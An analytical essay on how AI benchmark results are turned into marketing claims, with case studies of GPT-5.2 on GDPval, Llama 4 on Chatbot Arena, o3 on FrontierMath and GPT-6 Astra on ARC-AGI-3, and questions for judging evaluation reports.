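# When AI evaluation results become marketing, and how to keep evaluation reports diagnostic

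## What AI evaluation reports are for

An AI evaluation tests an AI system to learn what it can do, how it behaves or how risky it is. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let people compare systems. Developers, independent testers and governments publish the results. Some results appear as a scorecard, a table, rank, chart or grade that sums them up. Others appear at length in a system card, the document a developer issues with a new model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Engineers read these results to find faults, while customers, investors and legislators read them to decide what to buy, fund or regulate.

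Most AI evaluation results once appeared in academic papers. According to *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, researchers used to run benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large image-classification test, to learn whether a new training method worked. A method that did well on ImageNet tended to produce better models for other tasks too. The brief says developers now run benchmarks on finished models and offer the scores as a proxy for usefulness. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes its intended uses, how its makers tested it and its results for different groups of people. System cards descend from that proposal. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, according to research cited in *Can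 We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical publications. As companies took over from universities, benchmark scores began to appear in the posts announcing new models.

### One result, from test to headline

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI announced GPT-5.2 with a score of 70.9% on GDPval, a benchmark of office work built by OpenAI researchers. OpenAI documented both the test and the announcement in some detail, so readers can compare them and see what the announcement left out.

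The phrase "44 occupations" conveys little about the tasks in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The researchers picked the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP, then the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, often some reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. The researchers left out manual work and anything that depends on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people. They also gave the model the full context in the prompt, and found that performance fell when they gave it less. Their headline results came from a public subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation.

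The model version is the next detail to be dropped. GPT-5.2 is a family of three models (Instant, Thinking and Pro), and the 70.9% GDPval score is for Thinking at the highest reasoning effort that ChatGPT Pro subscribers could select. OpenAI published no GDPval score for Instant.

These results also depend a good deal on the harness, the software that handles a model's prompts, tools, memory and retries during a test. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave the earlier GPT-5 a general prompt telling it to check its work and look at its files as images, its win rate rose by five percentage points with no change to the model. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), notes under the GDPval results that GPT-5.2 Thinking has tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 Thinking lacks, and warns in the appendix that the research environment may give slightly different output from the product. A reader cannot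 tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the tools.

For the scoring, experts in the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled pairs of work, one piece by a model and one by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Graders agreed 71% of the time, so a different grader would have reversed a fair share of the individual verdicts. Graders also wrote down their reasons, but reporting the result as a percentage leaves out both those reasons and the disagreement.

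The choice of summary number had the largest effect. OpenAI put "wins or ties" at the top of its post and gave two stricter counts in the appendix. The row for ties below was calculated by subtraction from OpenAI's figures.

| GDPval, share of comparisons with professionals | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Clear wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
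| Ties (by subtraction) | 3.3% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| Wins when graders could not call a tie | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

The headline figure rose by 32.1 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, but less than half of that gain, 14.3 points, came from clear wins. The other 17.8 points came from ties. Counting ties is defensible, because matching a professional's work is a real achievement, but the breakdown appears only in the appendix.

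OpenAI claimed in the opening lines of its launch post that GPT-5.2 "outperforms industry professionals at well-specified knowledge work tasks". The word "well-specified" preserves an important limit from the research paper, but the claim leaves out the ties and the 29% of comparisons that the model lost. A day later Hawley (2025), writing for the trade site VKTR, reported OpenAI's claim as one of outperforming professionals on a majority of tasks. That fits the 61.0% from forced choices, but the model clearly won just under half of the comparisons.

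Purchasing decisions are less publicly documented. The analyst firm Constellation Research repeated the 70.9% figure in *OpenAI calls GPT-5.2 its most advanced model for work* and interpreted the launch as a return-on-investment case to business customers. Such customers need to know how often staff would have to redo the work. Patwardhan and colleagues had modelled this rework, with an expert who tries the model, reviews the output, tries again, and does the job by hand if nothing is good enough. In the launch post, OpenAI instead gave the speed and cost of producing the outputs (over 11 times faster than the professionals, at under 1% of the cost) and mentioned human oversight without giving its cost.

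Policy links scores to decisions more formally. Eriksson and colleagues explain that under the EU AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk, and are likely to matter in showing that high-risk systems are accurate and robust. A regulator who receives only the final score can't see what earlier steps left out, even though those omissions can affect the decision.

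### Diagnostic and promotional use

Diagnostic use of an evaluation result means using it to find out what a system does, where it fails and why, so that someone can make a decision or fix a problem. Promotional use means using it to win customers, investors, prestige or political support, whether or not the result is accurate. The terms describe how people use a result, so the same accurate result can serve both purposes.

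In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' reasons for rejecting each model's work. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed instructions, whereas GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. Over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Prompting the model to check its work removed the squares entirely and cut the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. The evaluation was diagnostic because it let the researchers trace a fault to its cause and partly repair it. About three months later, the same benchmark supplied the lead statistic for a product launch.

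A company with a better product can properly advertise its evaluation results, which are more useful to buyers than adjectives. The final percentage is enough for promotion, but people diagnosing a system's problems need most of the information it leaves out.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Promotion can also change what a score means. The economist Charles Goodhart gave the best-known version of this warning in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart* quotes his claim that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He was referring to the link between the money supply and national income, and so inflation. Central banks each targeted the measure of money with the steadiest link, and the link then broke down, most severely for the measures they had picked.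 In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart called the remark a humorous throwaway based on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell drew a darker conclusion from his work on evaluating social programmes. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Campbell thought the activity itself would get worse, whereas Goodhart was concerned with a measure that stops predicting.

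Car safety ratings are an everyday example. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, rated cars on how well they protected the driver when the front corner on the driver's side hit an obstacle. *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes how IIHS engineers ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. One did well enough for a good rating, and the other six ranged from poor to acceptable. *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (The Auto Channel, 2017) reported that some manufacturers had neglected the untested side, and the institute responded by adding a passenger-side test. The driver-side ratings were correct, but they had become a poor guide to the safety of the whole car.

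Much of the pressure to score well on tests affects AI models through training. Developers can tune a model to the format of a popular test, such as multiple-choice questions. They can also include test tasks or answers in the training data, on purpose or by accident, a problem known as contamination. Eriksson and colleagues recount a 2023 check in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The model regularly solved problems added before 5 September 2021 but none of the later ones, which suggests it had memorised the answers. The usual defence is a held-out test set, which the test's owners keep from developers so that nobody can train a model on it.

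### What can be wrong with a score

A complaint that some published score is misleading can mean several things, and the remedies differ.

The score may be false because someone invented or miscalculated it, in which case it needs a correction. False scores seem to be the least common problem. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), the safety researcher Lawrence Chan harshly criticizes launch announcements, but he calls outright fraud rare and considers specific claims about benchmark performance almost always correct.

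A true score may come from unusual conditions. Chan's example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in 2024 with a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a test of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions. OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o to reason in steps but compared it with rival models that had answered without such a prompt. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cuts its lead over Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, at 86.8%, from 1.9 points to 0.4. Both GPT-4o scores are true, but they differ in elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. OpenAI's caption disclosed the method for its own model but did not make clear that the rivals had not been prompted this way. Contamination is another such condition, and the publisher may not know about it. The remedy here is to state the conditions and test the rivals in the same way.

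Someone may also use an accurate, fairly obtained score to support too broad a claim. Stanford HAI gives the example of GPQA, a respected set of hard multiple-choice science questions, which companies have used to claim that their models reason like graduates. The problem is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability or risk that its users say it measures. High accuracy in arithmetic supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but it is weak evidence that the model is intelligent. Fixing this problem requires a narrower claim or a different test, because repeating the same test would not help, even under perfect conditions.

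OpenAI described GPT-5.2 Thinking, which scored 70.9% on GDPval, as its first model to perform "at or above a human expert level". The evidence for that is decent on self-contained, fully described tasks. It does not extend to whole occupations, where, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out, working out what the task is can take much of the effort. If the score misled anyone, it was by appearing to apply to occupations as well as tasks.

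### Four questions to put to a report

A reader who wants to know how much a report can teach them can ask four things of it:

1. Would the publisher have released the result if it had come out badly?
2. Can a reader see the failures and their causes?
3. Does the publisher state the conditions of the test?
4. Which decision would a different result have changed?

The first is a guard against selective reporting, where a publisher sees the results before choosing which tests, runs, model versions or conditions to make public. An outsider can rarely prove this. Chan noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o post covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks in Anthropic's Claude 3 announcement, and wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse on the other four. A published result that is unflattering to the publisher is better evidence of such a guard. The GDPval researchers, all writing for OpenAI, reported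 that a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, had done best, with 47.6% wins or ties. The GPT-5.2 post also reports that the Instant model's score for handling users' emotional reliance on it fell slightly, from 0.945 to 0.938. Pre-commitment is stronger still, because the testers fix and record the tests, conditions and thresholds before they see any results.

Eriksson and colleagues, drawing on an earlier review by Gehrmann and colleagues, point out that benchmarks often reveal little or nothing about how a model fails, information they consider crucial for safety and for enforcing policy. OpenAI's research paper breaks down each model's lost comparisons by cause, but readers of the company's launch post can only calculate that GPT-5.2 Thinking lost 29% of its comparisons, not learn why.

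The conditions of an evaluation include the exact model version, the reasoning effort, the harness, the number of runs and the grading method. The GPT-5.2 post reports these reasonably well, though readers have to go to the end for the full details. OpenAI lists the 40 of 237 tasks that it dropped from one coding test because they would not run on its systems. The general standard is lower. Of 24 prominent benchmarks in a study that Eriksson and colleagues cite, only four came with scripts for replicating the results.

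Publishers leave the question about decisions unanswered more often than any other. A report on a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks, should state the result above which the developer will add safeguards or delay release. The formatting failures led the GDPval researchers to write a new prompt. An average over 44 occupations is little help to an accountancy firm choosing software, because the firm cares about only one of them. Chan advises such buyers to keep a set of problems from their own work that current models cannot solve, and to try each new release on it. If the firm keeps those problems private, they also serve as a small held-out test set.

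## Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or calls a tie. Because visitors write the prompts, there is no fixed list of questions that a developer could train a model on. Researchers from several universities, including UC Berkeley, launched the site in 2023. The project was later renamed LMArena and is now a company called Arena. By spring 2025, it had collected about three million votes. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

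### How votes become a rating

A plain win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, β, and finds the set of strengths that best fits all the votes at once. The chance that a voter prefers model i to model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

The site then converts strengths into scores with the formula 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β. A model that leads another by 10 points should win 51.4% of their contests, leaving ties aside. A lead of 100 points means 64%, and 400 points means 91%. Two models can be compared even if they never meet, because shared opponents connect them. The method assumes that each model's votes are a fair sample, and the dispute described below centred on that assumption.

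### The two versions of Maverick

In early April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone can download. In its launch post, Meta reported an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. The score put Maverick second on the leaderboard, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

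Testers soon noticed that the Maverick they could download was a different model from the one on the Arena. Meta had acknowledged this in fine print, describing the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality", according to a report by The Verge that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Two days after the release, LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as it expected developers to, and that Meta should have said clearly that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters.

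LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge for themselves. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental model consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena also added the downloadable Maverick to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder cautioned that the gaps between scores are often marginal. The released model was respectable by other measures. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time, using an index built from many benchmarks.

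Despite its headline, heise online noted that the Arena's rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model experimental. The score of 1417 was real, but it belonged to a model that nobody outside Meta could download, and Meta gave no Arena score for the downloadable version. In response, LMArena announced an update to its leaderboard policies to support "fair, reproducible evaluations".

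### What LeCun alleged and what Meta denies

A more serious rumour at the time was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test sets themselves. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, called this "simply not true", as reported in ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*. Meta did not deny the claims about its Arena entry, and a spokesperson told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants".

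In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes the remark and his explanation that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Choosing a model to suit each benchmark is different from training on test questions, so LeCun's statement and Al-Dahle's denial can both be true.

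LeCun's allegation goes further than what Meta disclosed in 2025, because he spoke of benchmarks in the plural, though the quoted remark names none. Branford and Kraft describe the episode as admitted manipulation. Fortune (2026) likewise wrote that Meta "later admitted" to using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores. In its April 2025 statements, Meta acknowledged only that it had entered one custom variant on one leaderboard, which it said it had disclosed. The broader claim rests on LeCun, who was in a position to know but had left the company. It still affects how people read Meta's results. When Meta launched its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, Fortune recalled the Llama 4 episode and made its praise conditional on independent tests.

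### The Leaderboard Illusion

Within weeks of the Llama 4 release, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made a much wider complaint about the leaderboard itself in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. They disclose this and say they began looking into the site because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer contests than its rivals.

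"The Leaderboard Illusion" draws on records of about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The public records omit tests of unreleased models, so between January and March 2025 the researchers also used a script to collect 5,864 contests, asking the anonymous models who had trained them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in the period before Llama 4's release, ten from Google, seven from Amazon and none from academic labs. They found another 16 from Meta on the separate leaderboard for images. The researchers acknowledge that the method is approximate, and four of Meta's 27 variants were identified from only one or two answers. Developers did not have to publish these variants' scores, so they could test many and reveal only the best.

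Singh and colleagues also objected to unequal access to the Arena's data. A developer that serves its own model sees every prompt the Arena sends to it, and can learn from them what voters ask. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. One reason is that the site showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from OpenAI and Google appeared in about 34% of the sampled contests, compared with 3.3% for the busiest model from Reka, a small start-up. The site had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although it listed only 47 as retired.

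"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes an experiment on how much the data might help, using three fine-tuned copies of a small Cohere model. Arena contests made up none of the training data for the first copy, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. The copies were tested on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. Their win rates against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, fell slightly (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%), so the models had improved on Arena-style prompts without improving more generally. Such training can help because prompts recur. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January.

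The authors also entered their own models to see how much private testing could raise a score. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different candidates for another release scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

### Luck and real differences in the best of several

The identical copies show how a developer can gain simply by entering the same model more than once. For evenly matched models, a score based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. Suppose that a developer enters several equally good variants, each with a true score of 1300. Any one of them will come out too high or too low with equal probability. The highest of the group will usually be too high, and the expected error grows with the number of variants:

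| Equally good variants | Expected error of the best, in standard errors | In points, after 3,000 votes each | In points, after 2,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 10 | 12 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 13 | 16 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 14 | 17 |

Singh and colleagues use a simpler formula, √(2 ln N) standard errors for N variants, which is an upper bound and gives about 18 points for 50 variants after 3,000 votes. The effect is modest by either estimate. A 13-point lead corresponds to winning 51.9% of contests, though on a crowded leaderboard it can move a model up several places.

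The result changes when some variants please voters more than others. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, a spread Singh and colleagues use as an illustration. After 3,000 votes each, the best performer will score about 42 points above the average variant. About 4 of those points are luck, and the other 38 are a real difference that would remain however many more votes were collected. Singh and colleagues count the whole increase as bias. That seems wrong to me as a description of measurement error, although the increase is an unfair advantage if rivals can't test and select variants in the same way.

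Users benefit from that search only if the developer releases the winning variant and the voters' taste matches what users need. Meta didn't release its experimental Maverick. Luck is a poor explanation for that version's rank. In Cohere's trial, a gap of 38 points spanned nine models, so an error of 13 points could hardly account for a difference of thirty places. Voters most likely preferred the experimental version, with its long answers and emoticons. More votes can't settle whether that made it a better model, because that is a question of construct validity.

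### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* welcomed some of the recommendations and disputed six claims. Its objections vary in strength:

- LMArena pointed out that a claimed gain of 100 points from private testing came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. This objection stands. Singh and colleagues revised the figure to about 50 points for 20 variants, though the old one survives in a summary box. LMArena's own estimate, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, is close to the 14 in the table above.
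- It added that this bias disappears as new votes arrive. That is true of the part due to luck, but not immediately. If the votes from private testing stay in the total, doubling the number of votes only halves the error, and a developer advertises its score at launch, when the error is largest.
- On the identical copies, LMArena replied that their confidence intervals overlap, so the scores do not differ meaningfully. This is correct, and the revised paper prints the intervals. But a developer who can publish the higher score still profits from the noise.
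- LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9%, against the 8.8% it attributed to the authors. The smaller figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models to the revised estimate gives 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree. The correction leaves the estimated shares of OpenAI and Google untouched.
- The authors had described the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard as a 112% gain. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes. This stands too. ArenaHard rankings closely track the Arena's, but that correlation does not establish how much a model trained on Arena data would gain with human voters.
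- LMArena denied favouring large developers. Anyone may submit as many variants as capacity allows, it said, and it had helped Cohere test nine, more than OpenAI or xAI.
- It also denied having an unstated policy, since it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024. Yet it promised to state explicitly in future that all developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the published rules had left this unclear.

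LMArena did not dispute the count of 27 Meta variants. It said it sampled the best models more often to improve the site for visitors. That is a reasonable motive, but the practice still gives the leading developers more data. LMArena also said in its reply that it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with its ranking the experimental Maverick second in April.

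### The Arena in 2026

The university project has since become a business. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors, says the company collects human preferences so that organisations can gauge how models perform in practice. The company has a commercial reason to protect the leaderboard's reputation, but it also needs developers to keep submitting models. Singh and colleagues had already suggested that some of the site's problems came from a series of concessions to large developers.

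Arena's reply to the paper, which was still on its site in August 2026, included a plan to mark scores as "provisional" when more than ten models were tested privately in parallel. The label stays until 2,000 new votes have come in after release. Meta's 27 variants would have triggered it if they were tested at the same time. A developer testing exactly ten would avoid it, even though ten equally good variants produce about three-quarters of the expected error that 27 do. Singh and colleagues had asked for stricter rules, with a cap of perhaps three private variants at a time and permanent publication of every variant's score.

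## One model, several scores: o3 on FrontierMath and GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Meta's two Mavericks were different models under one name. Scores can also change because testers differ in how long they let a model work, what they let it remember between steps, and which version of the test they use. All of these may have contributed when OpenAI's o3 scored about 25% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in December 2024 and about 10% the following April. GPT-6 Astra's scores in September 2026 are easier to explain because the same testers ran the same model on the same tasks with two harnesses.

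### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of math problems written by more than 60 mathematicians, The Decoder reported. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, so a computer can mark it. Epoch kept the problems unpublished to keep them out of training data. At first, leading models solved fewer than 2% of them.

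OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 with a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said in the livestream that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI let it use a lot of computation on each problem. Four months later, OpenAI released o3 to the public, and it scored about 10% in Epoch's own test, according to BusinessGhana, which also quoted Chen's remark. OpenAI's published December results had included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's, but Chen's remark gave only the higher one.

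Epoch had no part in OpenAI's test, so it could only suggest reasons for the gap. OpenAI might have used a better harness or more computing power. Epoch's limits were fairly tight at the time. In November 2025 it raised its token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write per problem, tenfold to a million tokens because models were increasingly reaching the old limit.

The problems also differed. OpenAI's score apparently came from a set of 180, while Epoch used a later set of 290. This difference can't easily explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained the smaller one, those 45 answers would still have given the December system about 16% on the larger set, even if it solved none of the added problems.

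OpenAI had also changed the model. ARC Prize, a foundation that had tested a pre-release o3 on its own puzzles, called the public version "a different model" tuned for chat and product use. It also said that every released compute tier was smaller than the version it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the production model for cost and general usefulness. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that the released o3 also did significantly worse than the preview on ARC Prize's reasoning tests. Customers in April got a cheaper and weaker system than the one OpenAI had advertised in December, though nothing here suggests that the 25% was false.

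### OpenAI's stake in the benchmark

OpenAI had also paid for the test. Epoch's paper first acknowledged this support on 20 December 2024, the day of the o3 announcement, and by January 2025 Fortune (2025) was writing of "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, objected that many of the mathematicians had not known about the funding. To prevent leaks, Epoch had told them not to put the problems in email or shared online editors. The post's author believed that most of them expected the questions and answers to stay fully private.

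Epoch set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the statements and solutions, except for a planned held-out set of 50 problems, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November launch but got permission only ahead of the o3 announcement, and even then it did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. Epoch conceded that the contract had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an unnamed AI company was paying, and promised to disclose funding and data access from the start in future.

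A developer with this kind of access could train a model on the answers. It could also test experimental models on the problems and keep whichever changes helped, without training on them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to the LessWrong post that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Commenters wanted the promise in writing, and several pointed out that it did not cover using the problems to decide which changes to keep. People at OpenAI denied doing either for o3. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the 25% score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until the held-out set was ready.

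The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that OpenAI would own even the statements of the held-out problems. He wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. His objection has some force, because a company that has the problem statements can pay someone to solve them.

Epoch later came closer to what Romer wanted when it withheld from OpenAI both the statements and the solutions of 20 problems in Tier 4, an extra set of research-level problems from 2025. The table combines results from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

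| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where Epoch withheld them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

A model that had learned the answers should do better in the middle column. Epoch saw no evidence of over-fitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's result and found neither of the GPT-5.4 Pro differences statistically significant. The check is weaker than it looks because the withheld Tier 4 problems may be easier. Testers could estimate any difference in difficulty by comparing a rival model's scores on the two groups, since that model should have seen neither.

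These results concern later models, so they can't settle what happened with o3. But they are evidence against the harshest reading of the deal, Branford and Kraft's claim that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". The secrecy was a serious failure towards the mathematicians, but the held-out problems gave outsiders a way to look for contamination, and so far they haven't found any.

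### Faulty problems and a near-perfect score

In 2026, many FrontierMath problems were found to contain errors. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro in January, Epoch found a fault in the marking code for one Tier 4 problem and in the wording of another, and it raised several models' scores. It also found that several models had correctly answered a public problem as written, though the author had meant to ask something else. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that by May an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark.

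The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, or 42% of the original 350. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar. The old rankings were therefore more reliable than the old percentages, and neither of o3's scores belongs on a chart with results from the new version. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, at the top of the new leaderboards. Because OpenAI funded the benchmark, that result is some reassurance.

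OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, rounded to 98% in the text. This score fits 40 correct answers out of the 41 private problems. If those 41 include the problems Epoch withholds, Astra missed at most one of the withheld problems, so prior access can't explain the result.

OpenAI's reported Tier 4 score for a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, was less steady. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Fortune compared archived copies of the launch post and found that the score went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Those percentages would be 36, 32 and 34 problems out of 41. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model checkpoint, the harness and the run. That is plausible for such a small test, but a percentage with one decimal place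 doesn't show readers that variation.

By then Epoch had announced a successor, FrontierMath Erdős. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes it as a set of 68 significant problems that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026. Nobody can give a developer the answers in advance, because the problems have no known solutions.

### Astra's two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan their moves. The score depends on whether a player finishes and how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and says people can solve all of them.

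OpenAI began to question the harness after GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that staff looked at the games and found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the private reasoning Sol did before each move. So at every turn, the model had to work out the game again from a list of moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

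OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. One retains the model's private reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off the start. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth of its previous level. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

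ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways on its separate Semi-Private set. Its Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the context features that its developer built, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the full results:

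| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost in $ thousands, Standard harness | Cost in $ thousands, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

The adapter runs cost less at every level of effort, so OpenAI did not get the higher score by using more compute, as it may have done with o3. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter than its best score without it. In the Standard harness, Astra seems to have been limited mostly by memory.

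### What OpenAI claimed and what ARC Prize declined to claim

OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Its results table lists that score beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both from the Standard harness. In a footnote, OpenAI discloses that it ran Astra with its own harness and changed two settings "to better match real-world performance", but it does not mention that the other two models ran without those changes. OpenAI's GPT-4o announcement had the same weakness.

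Under equal conditions, the three scores are 62.7%, 7.8% and 30.2%, so GPT-6 Astra still has a very large lead. The unequal comparison spread anyway, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness. The caveat was available on launch day in the headline of Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

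ARC Prize called Astra a step change and reported that the model had used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. That figure comes from the adapter runs, a detail that the ARC Prize endorsement quoted in OpenAI's post omits. But ARC Prize declined to call Astra artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a saturated score would not prove AGI. It explains that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. This objection concerns construct validity, so it would apply equally to a score of 99.9% on the Standard harness.

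### The case for each number

The 62.7% score is better for comparing developers because a shared interface keeps them from tuning the harness to the test and lets readers compare any two models. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down.

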